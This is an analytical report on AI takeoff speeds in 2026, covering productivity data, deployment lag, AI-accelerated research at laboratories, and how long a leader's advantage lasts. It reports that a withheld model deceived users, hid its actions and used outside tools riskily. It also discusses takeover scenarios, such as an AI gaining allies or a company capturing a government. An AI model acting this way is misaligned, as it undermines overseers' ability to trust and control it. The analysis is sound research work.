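Productivity is a more direct measure of whether AI helps people get more done. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports average growth of 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. But the later period includes three years before ChatGPT,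 and its growth rate is close to the 2.1 percent average since 1947 reported in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

The latest productivity figure may rise, because the US government has since raised its estimate of third-quarter economic growth from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). If all the extra output came from businesses outside farming and nobody worked longer hours, productivity growth over the year would be about 2.4 percent instead of 2.1, which would still be unremarkable.

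This many people could use AI without changing these statistics much. Firms that use AI employ 32 percent of workers. As an invented example, suppose half of those workers use it themselves, and it makes them 30 percent more productive in a quarter of their work. Total productivity would rise by 0.32 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.3, or 1.2 percent. Spread over three years, that is 0.4 percentage points a year. Annual US productivity growth fell by more than twice as much between 2024 and 2025, from 3.2 to 2.3 percent, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a Polish newspaper report.

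### The predictions of 2018 and 2021

Christiano, Garfinkel and Drexler expected weaker AI to come into wide use before broadly superhuman AI, and in terms of how many people use it, they were right. Drexler was less accurate about the form it would take, since the most popular products are general assistants rather than separate services.

Christiano forecast that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. Neither has happened, so the forecast is still open. Growth of about 3 percent isn't strong evidence against it, because the forecast could still come true after ordinary growth through 2027. If growth doubled every year from the IMF's figure of 3.4 percent for 2027, it would reach 6.8 percent in 2028, 54 percent in 2031 and 109 percent in 2032. Output would more than double from the start of 2028 to the end of 2031, before its first one-year doubling in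 2032, so the takeoff would count as slow.

The forecast is more likely to be wrong if AI's abilities keep advancing much faster than its economic effects. If a laboratory built broadly superhuman AI in 2028 while the world economy was still growing at 3 or 4 percent, Christiano would have been wrong that slightly weaker versions matter almost as much, even though a billion people had been using weaker systems for years.

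Nearly everything that has happened so far is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2021 view, which already allowed for widespread, partly capable AI and for ordinary economic growth until very late. But the ordinary growth of 2026 is little evidence for his view over Christiano's, which also allows for it. It is now implausible that people will have met only narrow programs before general AI arrives. Byrnes's version of a sudden jump still fits what has happened, because he expects language models to spread widely and some other kind of AI to surpass them.

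### What sets the deployment lag

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why a technology can advance quickly and still take decades to change an economy. They distinguish invention, which creates a new method or capability, from innovation, which turns it into a useful product, and from diffusion, the spread of that product through society. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means persuading many law firms to adopt the tool.

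In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides on the essay, Narayanan further divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. Some people already make simple apps with AI, which is early adoption. Adaptation would mean that people expect different things from software, with many programs made for just one person. New models can therefore appear every few months without speeding up the later stages much. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who supports the argument, says that the pace of adoption sets the tempo of technological change.

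The evidence from firms fits this account fairly well. The roughly 6 percent of McKinsey's respondents who get the most from AI are more likely to have redesigned their work around it instead of adding it to existing routines. That redesign takes time, and a better model doesn't remove the need for it. About a fifth of respondents also said operating costs had limited their use of AI.

But suppliers can improve AI after people adopt it much more easily than they could with electricity or the steam engine. A factory that bought an electric motor in 1900 had the same motor five years later. Free ChatGPT users got GPT-5.6 Luna without doing anything when OpenAI made it their default model in August 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*). An improvement to the first chat assistant can reach a billion people in a week, although the assistant itself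 took years to reach that many. The deployment lag may therefore be much shorter for later capabilities than for early ones, at least where people can use them through a product they already have.

A more fundamental reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that businesses would need to adapt little to sufficiently capable AI. They have to reorganise around a tool that does only part of a job, because someone must decide which part to hand over and check the result. But businesses already know how to take on a remote employee, who gets an account, a manager and some instructions. US employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026. AI that could join a firm in the same way could spread about as fast as its developer could supply computing power.

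This would remove many delays but not all. Firms would still have to settle liability and guard against prompt injection, and regulators may require a licensed person to sign off on the work. Some of these problems could become easier once AI had a long record of reliable work, but building that record would also take time.

An AI that can replace a remote employee would need reliable judgement, lasting memory and the ability to learn a particular workplace. AI still lacks these abilities, so such a system would arrive late in the sequence. The slow adoption of today's uneven systems could then give way to rapid adoption of much more capable ones, and firms that had never used the early systems could go straight to the later ones. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens similarly argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that doesn't show that AI is like earlier technologies.

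The four-year lag used in earlier examples now looks too long if wide use means hundreds of millions of people, and too short if it means most firms. Nearly three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, four out of five US firms still didn't use AI. If wide use means that the economy depends on partly capable AI, it could still come either before or after broadly superhuman AI.

### Models that few people can use

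Even a billion users may have little experience of the strongest AI. Most ChatGPT users don't pay, and developers usually reserve their best models for paying customers. Developers also use and test new models before anyone outside can, and sometimes release a model only to selected partners or not at all, as they did in 2026 with several of their most capable models.

Claude Mythos Preview was among the strongest models METR had tested by March 2026. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners.

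OpenAI held GPT-6 Astra back for a shorter time. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached "critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety rules. On 3 September it began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. So the public can use a model while some of its strongest abilities remain available only to the developer and a few testers.

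At the end of September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to TVN24, the model strayed from its instructions too often and tended to deceive. It did not always disclose what it was doing, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this was risky. OpenAI instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, which was almost as advanced, followed instructions better and cost a fifth as much.

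Sol shows how a company can keep serving its customers without releasing its best model. A cheaper model that is almost as good can earn much of the money, which weakens the commercial pressure that Christiano relied on. The strongest models are also the most likely to have dangerous abilities, so caution alone could widen the gap between what developers have and what everyone else uses.

How much a delay in releasing models matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a laboratory that keeps new models private for a month has AI that can complete tasks about 1.2 times as long as the public's can. With a year's delay, the factor would be eight. If progress sped up until the length doubled every month, a three-month delay would produce the same eightfold gap. A review period that hardly matters today could then leave the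 public several generations behind without getting any longer. Broadly superhuman AI could therefore arrive when weaker systems were already in wide use, as the claim about order holds, but before the public or most governments had seen the systems that came just before it.

So far competition has kept such gaps short. Astra reached customers within weeks of OpenAI's warning, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed the withheld version within months. Firms take years to adopt AI, so in 2026 slow adoption probably left far more of AI's ability unused than laboratories' restrictions did. The laboratories hardly face this lag, because their staff know the models well, much of their work is already code, and they can start using a new model the day they finish training it.

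## 2023 to 2026: how the remaining gaps limit the speed of AI research

Uneven ability limits how much AI helps the laboratories that build it far more than slow adoption does. If AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes but people still have to decide which experiments are worth running, a project can't finish until they decide.

Computer designers worked out the arithmetic in the 1960s. Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a process. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and everything else takes as long as before,

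speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*)

If AI does its share almost instantly, the speedup becomes 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). If AI removes 90 days of work from a 100-day project, 10 remain and the project runs 10 times as fast. Removing 99 days leaves one, which makes the project 100 times as fast.

Now suppose that AI takes over another tenth of the original work every year:

| Time | Share of the work AI does instantly | Speed-up |
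|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 1 |
| 5 years | 50% | 2 |
| 8 years | 80% | 5 |
| 9 years | 90% | 10 |
| 9.9 years | 99% | 100 |

For most of the decade, the few tasks AI can't yet do well hold the project back, even though AI does more of the work every year. Most of the acceleration comes when AI learns the last of these tasks. A straight line through the first five years would predict only a threefold speed-up after ten.

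AI research needs far fewer abilities than the whole economy does. Training a better model doesn't require automating nursing or plumbing, so the bottlenecks in research could disappear while AI still trails people in many other domains. Faster research could then help AI surpass people in those domains sooner.

### Waiting for people

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic in 2026 as Claude wrote more of the company's code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, making the agents' own work instantaneous would make a session only 1.25 times as fast, while eliminating the waiting would make it five times as fast.

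An employee can keep several agents busy at once, so an idle agent doesn't necessarily mean lost time. The employee's attention is scarcer than the agents' time. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026.

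Amdahl's law leaves out this extra work because it assumes that automation only removes tasks. It also assumes that research methods stay the same. But if thinking takes almost no time or effort, a laboratory can plan its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them, partly avoiding the bottleneck.

The biggest omission may be computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs 10 percent. If AI proposed ten times as many experiments, researchers would still need the chips to run them. Even with enough chips, each further improvement may be harder to find than the last.

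### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, included many of these limits in his 2023 report "What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds". As Scott Alexander explains in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, Davidson ranks AI systems by effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. It grows when investors spend more, chips improve or researchers find better algorithms. AI can speed up all three, since impressive products attract money and capable systems can help design chips and software.

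Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of human work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. He thought the later system might need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute as the earlier one, with 10,000 times near the middle. He expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year for a while, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase would take four years. He estimated that the transition would take only about three years because AI would do more and more of the research along the way. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

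These figures describe what AI could do, not what firms would be using it for. With the four-year deployment lag from the earlier examples, systems available at the start of the three years would not yet be in wide use at the end. Partly capable AI would still have come first, because people have already adopted systems that could do less than 20 percent of the work.

The late acceleration in the model comes from the number of AI researchers a laboratory could run. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running a copy of it. In one of Davidson's examples, training takes 10³² operations over four months, or about 10⁷ seconds, so the laboratory's chips perform 10²⁵ operations a second. If running one AI researcher takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, a tenth of those chips can run 100 million of them. Davidson supposed that doubling the efficiency of the software would by then take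 four million researcher-years. With 100 million researchers, that would take about two weeks, which he rounded up to a month.

The division works only if 100 million researchers don't get in one another's way or run out of experiments. Davidson represented the bottlenecks with a parameter, *ρ*, that economists use to describe how easily one input can replace another. At zero, plentiful AI labour can make up for a shortage of anything else. The further *ρ* falls below zero, the more the scarce input matters. In a simplified version with two inputs, where AI's share *f* of the work becomes free,

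maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)^(−1/*ρ*)

When *ρ* is −1, this is Amdahl's law.

| *ρ* | Maximum at *f* = 50% | Maximum at 90% | Maximum at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| −0.5 (Davidson's value) | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

Davidson took −0.5 from the economic settings most similar to AI research. Nobody knows whether this value applies to a laboratory with millions of researchers and a fixed number of chips, and the table shows how much depends on it. Alexander found that most changes to Davidson's other assumptions changed the dates but didn't remove the acceleration. Assuming severe bottlenecks, or that extra researchers add little, did remove it, though he thought these assumptions required values that don't match what economists observe elsewhere. A preset of cautious assumptions also removed it.

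In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson said experiments that take weeks or months were the strongest objection to very fast progress. He didn't think they were decisive, because AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear and learn more from the data. Retraining also takes months, but a laboratory with much better algorithms could train for less time. If three months of training would give a 10,000-fold improvement, one month would still give an improvement of about 3,300-fold.

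Davidson explained diminishing returns with an example. One AI researcher writes three papers in three months, and the results make it possible to run two AI researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two need only two months, so progress speeds up even though the problems have become harder. If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows down. In general, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. Evidence from image recognition put AI very slightly on the accelerating side of that threshold, but Davidson called the data super noisy.

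### Milestones and weak links

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, divides the same period by skills in AI research instead of shares of the economy. Its forecast starts with a superhuman coder, which does the programming in AI research far faster than the best engineers. Next comes a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best people at choosing what to try. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than the best human researchers, and artificial superintelligence is far better than the best people at every cognitive task. The Project forecasts that algorithms will improve 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 times as fast at these four stages as they would with human researchers alone.

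By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 5 means that AI has made 80 percent of the work instantaneous, and a speed-up of 25 means 96 percent. AI already does the programming at the first milestone, so most of the fivefold gain between the first and second has to come from research judgement. If judgement improves more slowly than programming, AI could stay between these milestones for a long time.

Davidson's 20 percent threshold requires AI to be useful across much of the economy, but the superhuman coder in the AI Futures sequence could arrive before most firms had changed much. That sequence therefore leaves less time for economic adoption, although hundreds of millions of people might already be using weaker systems.

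The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti forecast a much slower acceleration than Davidson, although bottlenecks work in much the same way in both models. They call the tasks that people still do "weak links", because output depends on them however productive the machines become. In their projection, automation speeds up growth, but output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and only 19 percent higher by 2060. They base this on how automation has affected the US economy in the past. In Davidson's model, AI takes over the remaining tasks within a few years. The two forecasts differ mostly in how long the weak links last, and therefore in how long AI's abilities stay uneven.

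An economy-wide average may also be a poor guide to AI research, where the weak links are experiments, chips and judgement. Hospitals and building sites have weak links that a laboratory doesn't, and a laboratory could double its speed without visibly affecting national output.

### When progress sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists who published their paper in September 2026, asked when AI's contribution to research would keep progress accelerating with no growth in people or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

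return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

They use the Epoch Capabilities Index and set the return to research at 1, because algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year while research effort also grew about threefold. They set the slope that links the index to the logarithm of computing power at 6.5. One more index point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point ahead of Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make a laboratory's research at least that much more productive.

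To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is too little. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point may be even lower. But 9 percent is an average, and each new model in that period seems to have helped research more than the last, so the gain from the latest models could be higher.

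Feedback too weak to meet the condition for an intelligence explosion can still speed up research a great deal. Suppose people and chips alone would produce 10 units of progress, and each unit makes AI good enough at research to add another half. The 10 units lead to 5 more, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. In general, feedback of strength *k* multiplies progress by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*). Nine percent a point gives a strength of 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, which would eventually make progress about 2.5 times as fast. If the engineers were only twice as productive, the strength would be about 0.3 and the multiple 1.4. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) arrives at a similar condition and adds that AI needn't meet it at any particular level of capability.

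Uneven ability can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two equally expensive steps and AI cuts the cost of one to a hundredth. The total cost falls by almost half and then hardly changes, however much further AI improves that step. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a program runs at half of a chip's theoretical maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to a robot that helps pick apples and is very useful while there is fruit within its reach.

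The distinction in the economists' paper that matters most for the order of arrival is between narrow and broad capabilities. The feedback depends only on the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, and software can check much of that work automatically. AI could therefore improve quickly at programming and mathematics and much more slowly at business strategy or grant administration. The early crossing dates would then move earlier while the late ones stayed roughly where they were, which would give partly capable AI more time to spread. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still become broad if automated researchers discovered, for example, a method that lets a model learn on the job from a few examples.

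In a July note about an earlier version of the paper, published by METR (2026), two of the economists wrote that they didn't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How much research AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude carries out at each level of an Epoch AI scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude "collaborates" when it does large parts of a task under close direction and "leads" when it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1 percent of the work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. It at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. According to Mint's *AI's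 role in building AI surging?*, the measurements come from internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

If the 26 percent took no time at all, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because people still supervise that work, or larger, because Claude also saves time on tasks it doesn't lead. How much faster research has become therefore can't be calculated from the index. Its rapid rise is still informative, because earlier models were weak at long tasks with little direction.

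OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In a chart that Willison describes, the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 a day by late August. The company evidently finds the agents useful, but spending doesn't measure how much research they produce. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives March 2028 as OpenAI's target for a more capable AI researcher.

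Agents do worse when tested on whole research projects. In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but the agents failed at the part of research that remains once engineering is fast, and by Amdahl's law that part would limit how much research speeds up overall.

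METR compared AI agents with people in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 percent took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for about a 4 percent improvement. According to The Decoder, the agents made only small contributions. They started from a program that people had heavily optimised, so most of the easy improvements had already been found.

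Some evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving. In a comparison by Anthropic, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. However, a single decision is much easier to judge than a whole project, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

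Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity outside the laboratories by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. These figures would follow from Amdahl's law if coding were about 36 percent of the work behind a release and everything else took as long as before. Developers may also be writing more code that nobody needs, which would better explain the download figures. In either case, the share of code that AI writes, which was over 80 percent at Anthropic in May, is a poor measure of how much faster a company works.

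### Twice as fast at Anthropic

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic gave several estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work. In August it publicly described the gain as considerable but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version read by METR was less definite. The central estimate in that version was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. Later system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, gave a factor of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

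METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the first detailed outside estimate. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined results from unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

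METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, mostly by assisting people rather than working alone. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the newest internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI, about twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, this second doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' 15 percent condition if the new model were less than five index points ahead of Mythos 5. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a similar survey, and had pointed out that research could accelerate substantially well before AI automated all of it.

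The twofold estimate depends on how the data are analysed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

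METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers the pace several months ahead of *AI 2027* and writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation holds only if AI takes over the remaining research tasks about as easily as the earlier ones, and the case studies by Kirgis and colleagues give some reason to doubt that.

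A twofold acceleration is evidence that partly capable AI can speed up AI research, which many sceptics had doubted. It is weaker evidence that AI will surpass humans in the last domains sooner, because the index consists of tasks with clear answers, where a narrow acceleration would show up first. If the rate of progress doubled in every domain, the time between AI surpassing humans in the first domain and the last would halve, but if it doubled only where computers can mark the answers, the last domains would be as far away as before.

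Some bottlenecks may also last because developers choose to keep them. Davidson hoped that laboratories would insist on human approval for important decisions even when AI no longer needed the help. A developer could drop that requirement in a day, whereas a shortage of chips or poor research judgement would take longer to fix. A developer afraid of falling behind would have a strong reason to drop it.

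## How long a lead lasts and what it is worth

A laboratory that speeds up its research pulls ahead only if its rivals don't speed up just as much. Even then, the lead could be worth anything from a few months of extra sales to control of the world.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The most extreme lead is one large enough to let its holder dominate the world, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Someone could have such an advantage and never use it, out of caution or principle.

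A large gap in capability between the leader and everyone else seems most likely after a sudden jump. Suppose two laboratories are three months apart, and AI takes one week to go from human level to far beyond it. The leader's AI would finish this climb twelve weeks before the other laboratory's AI started, and in the meantime everyone else would have much weaker systems. If the climb took five years, the second laboratory would still be three months behind, but its system would be nearly as capable at every stage.

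Members of an online reading group on Bostrom's book discussed possible precedents in *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014). One suggested Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that many local people had joined the Spanish and that European diseases had weakened their opponents. Years later Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. Another suggestion was the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. A sceptic doubted that losing a few cities would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within it could hardly have done so.

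Another reader argued that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the world to gain a decisive advantage, because it could target a few armies or steal what others produced. Christiano disagreed, because he thought such an advantage would require very fast and surprising change. He argued that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and governments could seize its assets by force. The exception he took most seriously was an abrupt change in what resources matter. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became most of what mattered, a company's share of the world's resources could jump from 0.01 percent to 90 percent.

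### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

People who expect gradual progress usually reply that the runners-up will have AI almost as capable, so they can fight back, according to *Soft-hard takeoff* on Issa Rice's wiki. In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage. He thought a 30-year technological lead was probably enough to give one side such an advantage during the industrial revolution, though not during much of earlier history. If AI brings similar change 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and a company that kept its discoveries secret might hold one for several years.

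Kokotajlo withdrew this argument in January 2021. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world discovers 10 important ideas a year and the leading company has 30 that nobody else knows, which gives it a three-year lead. The 30-year lead it needs would be 300 ideas. If everyone then innovates ten times as fast, 300 ideas take only three years to discover, so a three-year lead would be enough. But the company's 30 ideas now give it a lead of less than four months, a tenth of what it needs.

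Whether a lead shrinks in this way depends on where the acceleration comes from. Kokotajlo compares two laboratories that share nothing to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks.

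AI that improves itself could make it easier for a leader to pull away. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which an AI does much of the work of improving itself. In *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, Grace observed that before this point most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving at a similar speed. After it, a leader that keeps its methods secret could accelerate alone.

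Kokotajlo still thought an advantage was possible if a single company did about 30 percent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Suppose the world in the example above comes to discover 1,000 ideas a year, and the company finds 300 of them and keeps them secret. It would have the 300 secret ideas it needs in about eleven months, as long as its rivals didn't rediscover them or have secrets of their own. Christiano accepted that a major nation could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company might take over the US government from within, through lobbying and activism made more effective by AI, rather than go to war with it.

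### What a six-month lead is worth

For a capability that keeps doubling,

leader's level ÷ follower's level = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If AI capability doubles every four months, a six-month lead is a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If it doubles every month, the same lead is a factor of 2^6, or 64.

The factor of 64 assumes that the follower stays six months behind. If a published discovery makes both laboratories four times as fast at the same time, the follower can complete the one and a half doublings it needs to reach the leader's current level in about six weeks. The lead then falls from six months to six weeks, but the factor stays at 2.8. Faster progress therefore widens the gap in capability only if the leader benefits from it first.

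A factor of 64 on a measure of AI is also very different from a factor of 64 in power. An AI that can complete 640-hour tasks instead of 10-hour ones doesn't give its owner 64 times as many factories, soldiers or votes. The extra capability may be worth nothing if both systems can already do the job, but if the weaker one always fails at an essential step, even a factor of 1.1 could be worth a great deal. Ratios of scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index mean even less, because its scale is arbitrary.

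### How far apart the developers are

Measured leads have been short. The scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in May 2026 show which company's best released model was ahead:

| Company in the lead | Model that took the lead | Date | Score | Time the company stayed ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 84 days |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | 29 days |
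| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 103 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 70 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | still ahead in May |

The lead changed hands six times in eight months, and the median completed stay in first place lasted about seven weeks. With a doubling time of four months, seven weeks of progress is a factor of 1.3. But OpenAI regained first place every time it lost it, and it led for about 80 percent of the period up to March. Most of the margins are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Grok 4 led o3 by less than a fifth of a point, while the plausible range for each was about ten points wide.

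Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give an idea of how long a capability remains exclusive to the companies that control it.

| What was measured | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch index, October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Cyber tasks, AISI, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
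| Cyber tasks, AISI, two models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber tasks, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |

The AISI estimates come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and the others come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI found that the gap in cyber capability between open-weight and frontier models had narrowed since 2025. Epoch AI's October result gives little sign that it kept narrowing, though that result comes from a different test.

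These lags measure how long ago a closed model first reached the level an open model has now. That can be very different from how long the open model will take to catch up, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) warns against confusing the two. Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch index, a level Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days after Kimi K2.6's release, GPT-5.5 Pro came out with a score of 159.4. When an open model would match that score can't be inferred from the five-month lag.

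The measured size of a lead depends on the test. Kimi K3, which came out later, set a new standard for open models, but British and American government testers found it far behind the leading US models at developing attacks on software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month lag on public benchmarks could therefore mean a real lag of seven or eight months.

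Unreleased models make all these estimated gaps less reliable. Epoch AI's table includes a Google DeepMind mathematics system that was unreleased and had no score, and in 2026 developers withheld several of their strongest models. If a leader keeps its new models private for three months while its rival releases its own immediately, an apparent lead of four months is really seven. If both wait three months, the apparent lead is accurate.

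### An advantage in one domain

A company could match its rivals on a general index of capabilities and still be far ahead in an important one. A reader of Kokotajlo's review distinguished a "broad" advantage, spread across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, overwhelming in a single important capability. A tall advantage wouldn't require broadly superhuman AI.

Cyber capability is the clearest candidate. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models could do only apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 but began to complete expert-level ones in 2025. AISI also tests whether AI can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. One of these tests involves 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in spring 2026 GPT-5.5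 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks, soon after Claude Mythos Preview. On 1 September OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model with the "critical" cyber capability it had warned of in August. Yet a later version of Astra often misjudged what its users wanted.

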